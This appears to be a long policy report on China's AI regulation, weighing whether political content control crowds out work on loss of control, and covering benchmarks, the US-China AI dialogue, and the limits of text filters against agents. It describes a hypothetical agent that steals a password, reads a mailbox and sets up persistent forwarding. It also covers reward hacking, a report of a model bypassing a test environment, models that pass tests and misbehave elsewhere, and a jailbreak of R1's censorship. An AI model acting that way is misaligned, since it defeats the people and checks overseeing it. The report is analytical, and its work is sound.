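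CAICT's updates did omit items related to loss of control for a while, but political questions did not replace them. Hallucination is mostly a problem for customers, and therefore for sales. ChinAI also found that only one of three important Chinese safety benchmarks, CAICT's, seemed to receive regular updates, so a shortage of sustained effort affects safety testing more generally.

Companies choose whether to take part in CAICT's safety evaluations. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT has invited companies to register for this year's first batch. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, companies probably join such programmes largely because a good score impresses customers. A company that expects to do badly on loss of control can stay away, but it must go through filing if it wants to offer a chatbot to the public.

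China also has a self-described counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of an international AI summit in Paris. Singer and Sheehan find its claim to strong government support credible, but it is unclear how much work it does. Four months after the launch, Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that little information about it was public. Its Chinese name translates literally as a "research network" for AI "development and safety", which suggests that it links existing institutions rather than being an agency with its own inspectors. The British and American institutes had both tested some companies' models by 2024. Unless CnAISDA has its own staff and can obtain models to test, its existence shows interest in AI safety more than work on it.

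Research papers give a somewhat better impression. In its review of Chinese safety research, Concordia AI found that more evaluations were checking whether models seek power or could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, where earlier ones had mostly looked for toxic, biased or forbidden content. Research into the inner workings of advanced models remained more limited. Concordia also runs a platform that evaluates models independently. Its *AI Safety in China* summarised the platform's results for early 2026 as improving safeguards against misuse and stagnating safety on loss of control. The summary covers frontier AI in general, so the stagnation may not be specific to China.

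A shortage of chips may also explain the limited testing. Several people told the Asia Society that American restrictions on computing power can undermine safety because they leave Chinese laboratories with fewer resources for evaluation. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Joe introduced the two analysts' work by suggesting that chip restrictions may make an AI disaster less likely. Both effects could occur, since a laboratory short of chips may train weaker models and also test them less. The Chinese complaint is self-interested, but computing power is a scarce resource that a content team and a loss-of-control team would both need.

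### Both concerns have grown

Content control and interest in loss of control have both increased since 2023. If regulators had a fixed amount of attention, more content control should have meant less interest in loss of control. Companies filed 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Over the same two years, Xi issued his global initiative, TC260 published the first Framework, and China's leading scientists took up the subject of loss of control.

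Content control has even made it easier to start regulating other dangers. In 2023, the CAC could reuse its algorithm registry for chatbots instead of inventing a new way to collect information from developers. Sheehan thinks the resulting system of registration, testing and expert-written standards has not dramatically slowed innovation, even as regulators have extended it to labels, companion services and, to a lesser extent, agents.

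TC260 has set up a working group devoted to AI safety, and its 2026 work plan names agent safety as one of six priorities for AI safety standards. These are signs that the committee is taking on more subjects and that content control has not used up its capacity.

The growth of China's regulatory system is only moderate evidence against crowding out, however. Interest in loss of control has risen almost everywhere since ChatGPT, and it might have risen faster in China without the chatbot rules. Most new uses of the system still concern what an AI shows or says to a user. A registry makes it easier to add a test for agents, but someone still has to write the test and make it compulsory.

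### Economic growth as a competitor

Content control and work on loss of control both compete with technology-driven growth, which Chinese leaders want very badly. Singer and Sheehan argue that China's AI policy has moved in cycles since 2017: leaders loosen the rules and use technology to support growth when they see the country as technologically weak, and reassert control when they see it as strong. The table shows official interest in loss of control during each of the four periods Singer and Sheehan describe.

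| Period | China's position | Content control | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up; growth around 6.5% | Few rules | Little official attention |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Confident; growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Strict new rules | One line in the 2021 ethical norms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT; growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Chatbot draft softened | Global initiative, first Framework |
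| Since early 2025 | Confident after DeepSeek, but a weak economy | Labelling rules | CnAISDA, later versions of the Framework |

If content control crowds out work on loss of control, interest in loss of control should rise when content control loosens and fall when it tightens. The period after ChatGPT's release fits this pattern, because the CAC softened its draft just as officials began to discuss human control. But ChatGPT itself could have caused both changes, since it showed China that it was behind and made advanced AI seem less remote. The period since early 2025 doesn't fit, because regulators added new controls on content while official warnings about loss of control became more detailed.

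The softening in 2023 also shows how strong the demand for growth can be. After the CAC published its strict draft, Chinese scholars held roundtables and suggested specific changes, and companies, particularly Baidu, lobbied quietly. The final version adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, was the second of seven bodies to sign it, after the CAC. In China, that order is a sign of influence.

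If the push for growth could weaken content control, which the CAC defended, it could more easily block a duty to test for loss of control, which had no comparable agency to defend it. The planning agency also promoted assessments of how new regulations would affect the economy and business confidence. Most content rules already existed, so a new duty on loss of control would face more of this scrutiny. The same push delayed the comprehensive AI law, which would have been an obvious place for such a duty.

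Growth does not explain why content came first. The most likely form of crowding out involves both growth and content control. Companies and economic planners may accept only so much regulation, and content control may account for most of it. A proposal to make companies prove that they can stop their agents would then fail because the total burden is already high, even if officials and engineers had time to work on it. Singer and Sheehan's account is consistent with this, but it doesn't include a case in which officials rejected a safety rule for that reason.

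Officials may also think the danger is far away. In the report covered by Concordia's newsletter, the state-affiliated think tank accepted that human-level AI might escape control, but ranked the problem a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon. Officials who held that view would spend little on the problem even if they had no chatbots to censor.

### Telling crowding out from a late start

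If Chinese laboratories trail American ones because they started late, the gap should narrow as models improve and researchers gain experience, with Chinese laboratories publishing the kinds of tests that American ones published a few years earlier. If content control is crowding out work on loss of control, the gap would last and would be widest at the companies with the heaviest content duties.

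The exemption for AI that a company uses only in-house could let researchers compare Chinese laboratories that have public chatbots with those that don't, matching them on models, staff and computing power. They could count the people and computing time that each laboratory devotes to work on loss of control. If the laboratories without chatbots devote no more, content control is probably not what limits this work at the others. Close matches may be hard to find, because a developer that avoids the public market probably differs in other ways too.

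Staff records from before and after a company's first filing would be more revealing, because they would show whether people who had worked on deception or shutdown moved to the question bank and whether they returned. Without the company's help, researchers could make a rough estimate from job advertisements and the authorship of papers. For regulators, the equivalent measure would be the share of TC260's new standards that require a test of whether an agent can be stopped.

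The mandatory standard on agents that China has begun to draft could be the best test, if it includes such a requirement. If companies responded by hiring people and publishing results while their content work continued as before, that would mean they had the capacity all along and lacked only an instruction. If they instead took engineers off content work to meet the new duty, then sent them back before the next filing, that would mean the two jobs were competing for the same people.

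## Are political control and human control of AI treated as one problem?

According to the conflation hypothesis, Chinese companies and officials often see content control and work on loss of control as the same job, because they use the same words, tests and offices for both. A company that sees them as one job can't move engineers between them.

The officials who write China's AI policy mostly distinguish political control from human control of AI, and in 2026 they prescribed separate measures for AI agents that go wrong. The shared vocabulary causes more problems where nobody has to specify a measure, as in voluntary pledges and diplomatic talks.

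### Do China and the West fear the same things?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Scott Singer of Carnegie had drawn a similar conclusion from the pledge on AI *anquan* that seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024. He saw a "strong similarity" between Chinese and international thinking about the safeguards needed to prevent "catastrophic AI risks".

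Alex Colville of China Media Project quoted both men to disagree with them. He argued that Chinese companies and scientists can't act freely on their own worries, because the Party wants AI as a source of national strength and keeps its political goals central. He also argued that important parts of what the Chinese state calls safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Western safety researchers discuss AI that helps authoritarian governments shape public opinion as one possible catastrophe, and Colville thinks the content control in China's version of AI safety makes this more likely.

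Clark and Colville could both be right, since two governments can list the same danger and rank it differently. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and prioritise them. The remaining, narrower dispute is whether a Chinese company that promises AI *anquan* has promised anything about loss of control.

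The timing of the pledge slightly supports Singer's reading. In September 2024 Sheehan told Colville that the Party had mostly used AI *anquan* to mean ideological security, political stability and acceptable content, but that over the previous year officials had also begun to use the term for potential catastrophes. Some explanations of the 2024 plenum decision borrowed terms that officials had once used for large industrial accidents. By December the companies could have meant either sense, or both.

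### The companies' pledge

The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu, Huawei, the internet security firm Qihoo 360 and a subsidiary of ByteDance. They published the pledge in Chinese and English, and some of its vocabulary also appears in the filing standard for chatbots.

| Chinese | English | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 人工智能安全承诺 | AI safety commitments | Name of the pledge |
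| 人工智能安全 | "AI safety and security" | The pledge, in its own English version |
| 主要安全风险 | Main safety and security risks | The filing standard's list of 31 risks |
| 测试题库 | Test question bank | The filing standard |
| 社会主义核心价值观 | Core socialist values | First class of risks in the filing standard |

The word *anquan* (安全) appears in the first three rows. "Safety and security" is a fair translation, but an American reader will probably think of accidents and hackers, while a compliance officer in Hangzhou may think first of the 31 risks.

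The companies proposed a system for testing models during development, including red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into behaving badly. The ambiguity matters most here, because a company could truthfully say it had red-teamed its model after doing either of two different exercises. At an American laboratory, a red team might try to make a model deceive its operators or help someone build a weapon. In the filing standard, the corresponding exercise is the question bank, with politics at the top of the list.

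Colville argues that the pledge puts political security first, mainly on the grounds that ten of its signatories also helped write the filing standard. He adds that the standard had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so the signatories knew about it when they signed. Two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan also contributed to the standard.

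But TC260's passage on AI that can deceive people or copy itself is in the February 2024 version. Anyone who followed the drafting would have seen both kinds of danger in one text, and then seen the committee drop one. The two scientists also count against Colville's argument, because people who have worked on both subjects are unlikely to confuse them.

Singer's reading has a different weakness. A promise to test for catastrophic risks is easy to make if nobody asks for the results. If most of the signatories had since published tests of whether their models accept correction or shutdown, the pledge would look like the consensus he described. As the previous section showed, state-linked institutes publish more of this work than companies do.

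### Three chatbots

Colville asked DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5, "can you recommend any Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programs?" All three models come from companies that had signed the pledge or helped draft the standard. The sample questions that accompany the filing standard treat efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as "undermining national unity".

GLM-4.5 was as evasive as R1 and gave a stock reply about the government's work to preserve traditional culture. Qwen3's answer was more helpful but still included advice to appreciate Uyghur culture "within the boundary of maintaining national unity and social harmony".

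He also gave Zhipu's model a sample-set question about Taiwan's democratisation. It replied that "there is no such thing as a 'democratization process' in Taiwan" and treated the subject as separatism. Colville points out that Zhipu regularly sends representatives to international meetings on AI safety.

Three models are too few to show how common such answers are, and he didn't pick them at random. Even in a random sample, two evasive replies out of three would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 9 to 99 per cent for the share of Chinese models that evade the question. He also doesn't report how often he repeated the question or how any Western model answered it.

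The larger problem is that Colville's test measures whether Chinese chatbots avoid certain subjects, and Clark and Singer don't deny that they do. A model's answers about Xinjiang don't show whether it would obey a command to stop. The test does show that companies can join international talks on AI safety and still censor their models. To show that companies confuse censorship with safety, Colville would have needed evidence of one offering its political test results as proof that it could control its model.

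### How an average hides a failure

A safety benchmark can produce something close to that proof by accident if it combines political content and dangerous behaviour in a single score. CAICT, for example, has put items on dangerous behaviour into its general safety benchmark. Testers who write separate items for these dangers clearly know the difference, but a customer or an official may see only the total.

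The weights and scores below are invented and don't come from CAICT or any other real benchmark. Each score is the percentage of tests the model passed.

| Category | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | 40% | 98 | 85 |
| Other content, such as discrimination and privacy | 30% | 95 | 85 |
| Help with weapons and cyberattacks | 20% | 90 | 90 |
| Loss of control | 10% | 30 | 95 |
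| **Total** | **100%** | **88.7** | **87.0** |

Model A ranks first with 88.7 points, although it failed 70 per cent of the tests for loss of control. Its political answers earned 39.2 of those points. Passing every test for loss of control would have added only seven points, so a company that wanted a better ranking would have little reason to start with those tests.

The filing standard's combined pass mark for answers could produce the same result. If TC260 added "refuses to stop" as a 32nd risk, with 20 questions in a bank of 2,000, a chatbot could fail all 20 and still pass easily.

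Averages work better for judging content than for judging loss of control. A chatbot that gives ten bad answers in a thousand has caused ten small problems, which the company can correct one at a time, but if an agent escapes once in a thousand tasks, its developers may not get another chance to correct it. A separate pass mark for loss of control would solve this, and TC260's filing standard already has separate pass marks for training data, answers and refusals.

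### Separate risks, separate remedies

The best evidence that the two are not treated as one problem is a policy on AI agents that the CAC issued in May 2026 with the state's economic planning agency and the industry ministry. According to CNA, it lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers are to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself, and they keep the final say.

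These measures wouldn't help with a forbidden answer about Taiwan, just as the keyword lists in the filing standard wouldn't help with an agent that deletes the wrong database. The CAC is responsible for both. It is also the agency most likely to treat loss of control as a content problem, so the policy is stronger evidence that the two problems are treated separately than a similar text from the science ministry would be. However, CNA doesn't report how anyone would test whether a developer had complied, and the distinction may disappear in practice if inspectors know how to check for only one of the problems.

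The Framework makes the same distinction by listing the two risks separately. The essay on *Qiushi*'s website also makes it, by separating what an AI says from what it does.

Deepfakes are a borderline case because they are both dangerous and political. Sheehan told Colville that "AI safety" in recent policy documents didn't cover them. He took the term to mean AI escaping human control or other very large catastrophes. He thought that if one company's image generator would produce a forbidden deepfake and another's wouldn't, officials would see a compliance problem for the CAC to handle, and perhaps a company that wasn't trying very hard. This was Sheehan's impression in 2024 rather than an official definition, but it suggests that the distinction was already familiar then.

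State media made the distinction again before the autumn talks with the United States. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, proposed an agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The first item was to agree what counts as a "major risk" and which model behaviours amount to serious loss of control. Deepfakes came up only in the third item, as a threat to social trust and a reason to let more countries take part.

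The people who draft policy in Beijing therefore seem unlikely to treat political control and human control of AI as entirely the same problem. People who rely on labels, including foreign diplomats, may still partly confuse the two. For example, a manager might hear that a model has passed its *anquan* assessment and not ask what the assessment covered.

### A dialogue with two names

Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors", which is a concern about misuse. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University expected a broader agenda and suggested it might also include AI's effect on youth employment.

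China and the United States don't quite agree on when their AI dialogue began. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two countries had already held their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The American side described the talks planned for November as the first (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

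The two sides also use different names for their AI talks. During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the leaders agreed to hold talks in November and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called the talks a dialogue on artificial intelligence. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House called them the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

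Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported. This reply is polite but doesn't commit China to anything. Two days later the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, still used the term "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue".

The quarrel matters because it adds an American ambiguity to the Chinese ones. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability, but Trump uses "SI" for all AI, including systems that armies and companies already have. An agreement to keep "SI" under human control could therefore apply to that hypothetical AI or to existing software, such as programs that sort drone footage.

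At a press conference on 28 September, a foreign reporter suggested that China was conceding more than the name. The reporter said China had favoured a broad approach that included ethical rules and human control, while the United States wanted a narrower one, limited to safety and warnings between particular parties. Guo repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel but didn't say whether China's position had changed, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

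The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific summit. According to United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the AI dialogue was due to follow on 27 November, with Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng heading the two sides. Trump and Xi were expected to meet once more in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

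### One meeting, two agreements

The US and Chinese governments both supported human control of AI at the Shenzhen meeting, but their accounts of what they agreed differ. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported his words alongside Xinhua's account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control".

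The Chinese version is broader and vaguer. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, noted that China's foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement Bessent described. An American official who later accused China of breaking the agreement would have no shared text to cite.

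Even under the American version, the two governments still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out. "Human control" could mean that a commander approves a whole operation and leaves the choice of targets to software, or that he confirms every strike. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden had reached a more concrete agreement that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

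The incident channel has the same problem. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* were mostly thinking of physical or economic damage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gave the example of an AI accidentally carrying out a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an agent that enters websites without permission would be a likely trigger.

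Neither man mentioned political rumours. Yet the minister of state security put AI-written rumours first among his six risks, and a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask for a warning when an American model starts producing them in bulk. The Americans would probably see this as a demand to police speech. If the two sides left "incident" undefined to avoid this argument, they would have it during an actual incident.

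Secrecy and suspicion would make that worse. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom The Straits Times also quotes, asks how either government would convince the other that a runaway agent in its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. Such an agent could come from a Chinese company as well as an American one. CNA reported that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Triolo told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that requires companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

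The phrase "testing before release" may cause the most confusion, because it sounds specific. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said on 10 November he expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Two weeks later, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

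China already requires testing before release. In 2023 its companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules. But the required tests mainly cover content. If the United States asked for tests before release and China described its filing procedure, the two sides could agree completely without discussing whether a model would resist being shut down.

### When each side doubts the other's fear

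Some hopes for restraint in the race to build advanced AI depend on shared fear. If both governments believe that a reckless project could produce an AI nobody can stop, each has a reason to hold back and can expect the other to do the same. This works only if both fear roughly the same thing and each believes the other's fear is genuine.

A calculation shows how conflating political control with human control would affect the first condition. Suppose a government values a successful crash programme at 10 points and an escaped AI at minus 100. If it thinks the chance of escape is 20 per cent, the programme is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 points, and it should hold back. Now suppose its officials mistake good results on political tests for evidence of control and lower their estimate to 2 per cent. The programme is then worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8 points, so they go ahead. The numbers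 are invented, but they illustrate a real danger. An American planner who knew only that Chinese leaders were terrified of uncontrolled AI would wrongly expect restraint.

The second condition already looks doubtful. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Asked about the debate on 14 September, Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. CNA reported that China Daily compared the companies' proposal to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The state newspaper Global Times called Anthropic's position a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China.

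Beijing may still think the danger is real, despite these replies. The Global Times editorial argued that excluding China would increase the risk of loss of control. The day after his "fearmongering" remark, Guo called for stronger safeguards, according to ETV Bharat. In the same statement he promised AI that was "safe, reliable and controllable", the old formula that can also refer to ownership and supply.

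Beijing doubts that the American companies are sincere, and it has some reason to be unsure. On the day Guo condemned fearmongering, Trump dismissed the warnings as a "global warming scam". Two months later in Shenzhen, he called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". A Chinese analyst asking whether America fears losing control of AI would find company bosses who say they do and a president who mostly says he doesn't. American analysts have the opposite problem with China, where the leaders issue the warnings and the companies say less.

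### AI safety in parallel

In July 2026, after the Beijing summit, Sheehan proposed "AI safety in parallel", a way to make progress without a shared definition or shared fear. Each country would reduce the risks from its own AI, whatever the other does, because it considers this essential to its own security. They would exchange warnings about new dangers and methods of testing for them through the official dialogue or, on less sensitive subjects, through unofficial meetings of experts. He treats binding agreements as a bonus.

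His examples are specific enough to avoid the ambiguity of the word *anquan*. He wants the two sides to compare how they test whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade a human operator. A test for evasion would be hard to turn into a test of political answers, because it requires an operator, an instruction and a record of what the model did next.

Such exchanges carry a risk, because knowing how to test for a dangerous ability can help someone build it. Sheehan would weigh a technique's safety benefit against how much it adds to a model's capability. If it would make a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, he thinks the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it. The effects of real techniques won't be known so precisely, and officials who distrust each other will estimate them differently. If the technical details are too sensitive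 to share, he suggests discussing general approaches to testing instead.

Sheehan doesn't expect either government to trust the other. If Chinese officials said they took a danger "very seriously", the Americans couldn't simply believe them. But he thinks it often becomes clear in a long conversation whether the other side has thought about a problem and worked on safeguards. Such a conversation would also be a fairly good way to test whether Chinese officials treat political control and human control of AI as one problem. An American could ask what happens when an agent ignores a command to stop, and note whether the reply is about permissions and servers or about the question bank.

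The official dialogue isn't ideal for this. Sheehan warned against AI talks in which China offers more safety in return for American chips, because he doubts that a half-hearted concession to another country would make anyone's AI safer. Yet the two governments placed their dialogue within trade consultations, under officials who also negotiate tariffs. Sun Chenghao thought that discussing chip exports separately might improve the atmosphere. It might also show whether Chinese officials want to talk about loss of control when doing so can't win them trade concessions.

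Sheehan admits that safety in parallel may prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops. It works best for dangers that a country would want to prevent even if there were no other countries. It is less useful in a race where each side believes its own systems are controllable, and it can't help much if one side has been testing the wrong thing.

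## Can tools built to control what a model says control what an agent does?

Most of China's tools for controlling what a model says can't control what an agent does, because they examine text, and an agent can do damage in steps that leave nothing objectionable to read. Two of the tools are partly useful for agents. Training changes the model itself, and orders to suspend a service stop whatever is running on the company's computers. In 2026 Chinese regulators began asking developers for other kinds of tools, but the mandatory standard that could require them is still in preparation.

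### An office agent and six tools

Suppose an agent at a company in Hangzhou has to add up the quarter's travel expenses. It is allowed to read only one shared folder, but some of the receipts are in the finance director's mailbox. The agent finds her password in an old script, logs in, copies the receipts and sets up a rule that forwards future ones to itself. Then it submits a correct report: "Travel costs for the third quarter were 412,000 yuan." When an administrator later withdraws the agent's access to the folder, the rule keeps forwarding receipts.

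An agent could break into a mailbox without being asked to and without writing a forbidden sentence. This example is hypothetical, but developers have seen milder versions of it. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese laboratories' technical papers describe agents exploiting network access that their test environments allowed, and sometimes crashing internal systems.

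| Tool | What it examines | Would it notice the log-in? | Could it stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Documents, before training | No | No |
| Training to refuse | Nothing while the agent works | No | Perhaps, if the training covered unauthorised actions |
| Keyword and classifier filters | Questions and answers | Only if engineers also apply them to commands | Only if engineers also apply them to commands |
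| Question banks | Answers to set questions | No | No, though a failed test could delay release |
| Registration | Information from the company | No | No |
| Suspension order | Nothing; officials need a report first | No | Mostly, on the company's own servers |

Data filtering keeps unwanted documents out of the training data, so the model is less likely to learn what they contain. Removing detailed instructions for attacking networks might make an agent less dangerous. But the office agent needed only a password and a log-in page, and a model has to know about those to do office work.

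Filtering also can't remove habits that a model picks up from rewards. Developers train agents partly by scoring their work, and an agent that scores better by cheating learns to cheat. Researchers call this reward hacking. Colville quotes a June 2026 paper by Alibaba's Qwen team that calls it "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective".

To train a model to refuse, developers show it requests paired with the answers they want, and adjust its parameters until it responds to similar requests in the same way. The model learns to recognise bad requests, but the office agent was asked only to add up travel expenses, which is harmless. Developers could use the same technique to train an agent to stay under human control, but they would need examples in which the right response to a missing permission is to stop and ask, rather than more questions about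 Taiwan.

A model's good behaviour in conversation is also a poor guide to how it will behave as an agent. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee cite research in which agents were more prone to unsafe behaviour than the models they were built on. DeepSeek may be an example. VentureBeat mentions a finding by NIST, the American standards agency, that DeepSeek is twelve times more susceptible to agent hijacking, presumably compared with American models. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

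Filters are easier to adapt. A keyword filter compares text with a list, and a classifier is a model that estimates whether a text belongs to a forbidden category. An agent's commands are text too, so engineers could use a classifier to block suspicious ones before the computer carries them out. The political keywords would not help with this. The filter would also need data on the agent's permissions, because the command to open a mailbox looks the same whether or not the agent has permission.

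Question banks test one answer at a time, whereas an agent's task may take hundreds of steps. Suppose one in a thousand of an agent's steps is unauthorised, which would be an excellent error rate on a question bank. If each step carries the same independent risk, a 200-step task has about an 18 per cent chance of including at least one unauthorised step (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰).

A model can also pass a test and misbehave elsewhere. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, on mixtures of harmless answers and code with security flaws. The models seemed well behaved in standard tests, whatever the mixture. But when the opening instructions were about coding, they gave bad answers more often, and the rate rose with the proportion of flawed code in their training.

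Registration lets officials know who runs a model and whom to contact after an accident, but it doesn't let them monitor what the model does. A company that uses an agent only in-house doesn't have to register it. According to Colville, separate rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Other companies may therefore not learn from these incidents.

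An order to suspend the service comes closest to what this report means by control. If the office agent's model runs on the developer's servers, shutting down the model stops the agent, although the forwarding rule remains in the director's mailbox. But somebody has to discover the problem first. The order also can't stop every copy of an open model, which anyone can download. TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 of the Framework that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that developers can't repair all copies at once.

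Ordinary permissions and logs would have been much more useful against the office agent. The mail server could have required a code from the director's phone, or alerted an administrator to a log-in from an unfamiliar program. Singapore's guidance on agents starts with this kind of control, according to *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The guidance tells organisations to limit an agent's "action-space", meaning the tools and systems it can use, and to consider beforehand whether its actions are reversible. Such limits work even if the model's training has failed.

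### How reliably do Chinese models censor themselves?

Content control works fairly well on political answers, at least against ordinary users. Most of the measurements concern DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025.

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked R1 30 questions in English on each of 96 sensitive topics. They also collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censors and tried them on other DeepSeek models. They excluded from this set any prompt that at least one of three American models flagged as harmful, so that ordinary safety refusals wouldn't count as political.

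| Model | Sample | Censored answers |
|---|---|---|
| R1, through DeepSeek's online service (Qiu and colleagues) | 646 topics | 1.9% blocked or blank; about 11% with none of the topic's keywords |
| R1 (Naseh and colleagues) | 2,880 questions | All answers on 66 topics; over 90% on 20 more |
| DeepSeek-V3 (Naseh and colleagues) | 10,030 prompts that R1 censors | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models trained on R1's answers (Naseh and colleagues) | The same 10,030 prompts | 0.15–0.30% |

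The first two rows seem to contradict each other because the researchers counted different things. Qiu and colleagues counted an answer as censored only if it was blocked, blank or contained none of the topic's keywords. A stock paragraph declaring that Taiwan has always belonged to China contains the word "Taiwan", so they would not have counted it. Naseh and colleagues did count such paragraphs, which made up 97 per cent of the censored answers in their larger collection. The lower figures therefore probably miss a lot of political steering. The higher ones come from questions about the most sensitive subjects, so they don't describe everyday use.

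The censorship also weakens when the prompt's language or the model's host changes. When Naseh and colleagues translated their 10,030 prompts, R1 censored 99.6 per cent of them in Chinese but 81 per cent in Korean and 61 per cent in Farsi. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 800 answers from various models to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects. R1's answers differed significantly from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but the answers from a version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not.

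Alibaba's Qwen shows the same pattern as DeepSeek. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), it refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about figures from other regions. Some apparent refusals in that study, however, only meant that a model didn't know the person.

A determined user can usually get around R1's censorship. Naseh and colleagues bypassed it in 97.9 per cent of cases by writing a stock phrase at the start of R1's reasoning. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts, and its version censored none of the 10,030 prompts. This helps users who want to read about Tiananmen, but it is a bad sign for anyone hoping to control agents with similar training. A safeguard on an agent has to hold in unfamiliar settings, even when breaking it would help the agent finish its task.

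### Does withholding facts make a model less reliable elsewhere?

If training a model to withhold facts made it less honest in general, content control could make loss of control more likely. The evidence for general dishonesty is weak. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* also includes 100 questions about sensitive American politics, on which R1 didn't differ significantly from the other models. Its political training seems to have affected only the subject it covered, at least for ordinary questions.

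The evidence of an effect on reasoning is better. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, and engineers can read this text to see what the model is planning. Qiu and colleagues often found sensitive facts in R1's reasoning that were missing from its final answer. This is partly reassuring for a supervisor, who could learn more from the reasoning than from the answer. But in the censored answers that Naseh and colleagues collected, R1 had skipped the reasoning, so a supervisor would have had none to read.

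Naseh and colleagues then tested whether this behaviour spreads. They trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples, adding up to 30 censored answers about Taiwan. With all 30, the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also censored more questions on other Chinese subjects, and it more often skipped its reasoning on questions about biology, chemistry and physics. Its answers didn't get clearly worse. It scored 81 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 85 per cent without the censored examples, and 43 per cent on a difficult science test, up from 42 per cent.

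A few political examples can thus make a model's reasoning harder to inspect on unrelated subjects, though the evidence comes from one experiment on one small model. Skipped reasoning may also be a symptom of censorship rather than its cause. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 cut its reasoning short in 96 per cent of refusals. Yet when the researchers forced the model to cut its reasoning short, it refused only three of 100 questions.

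#### CrowdStrike's test

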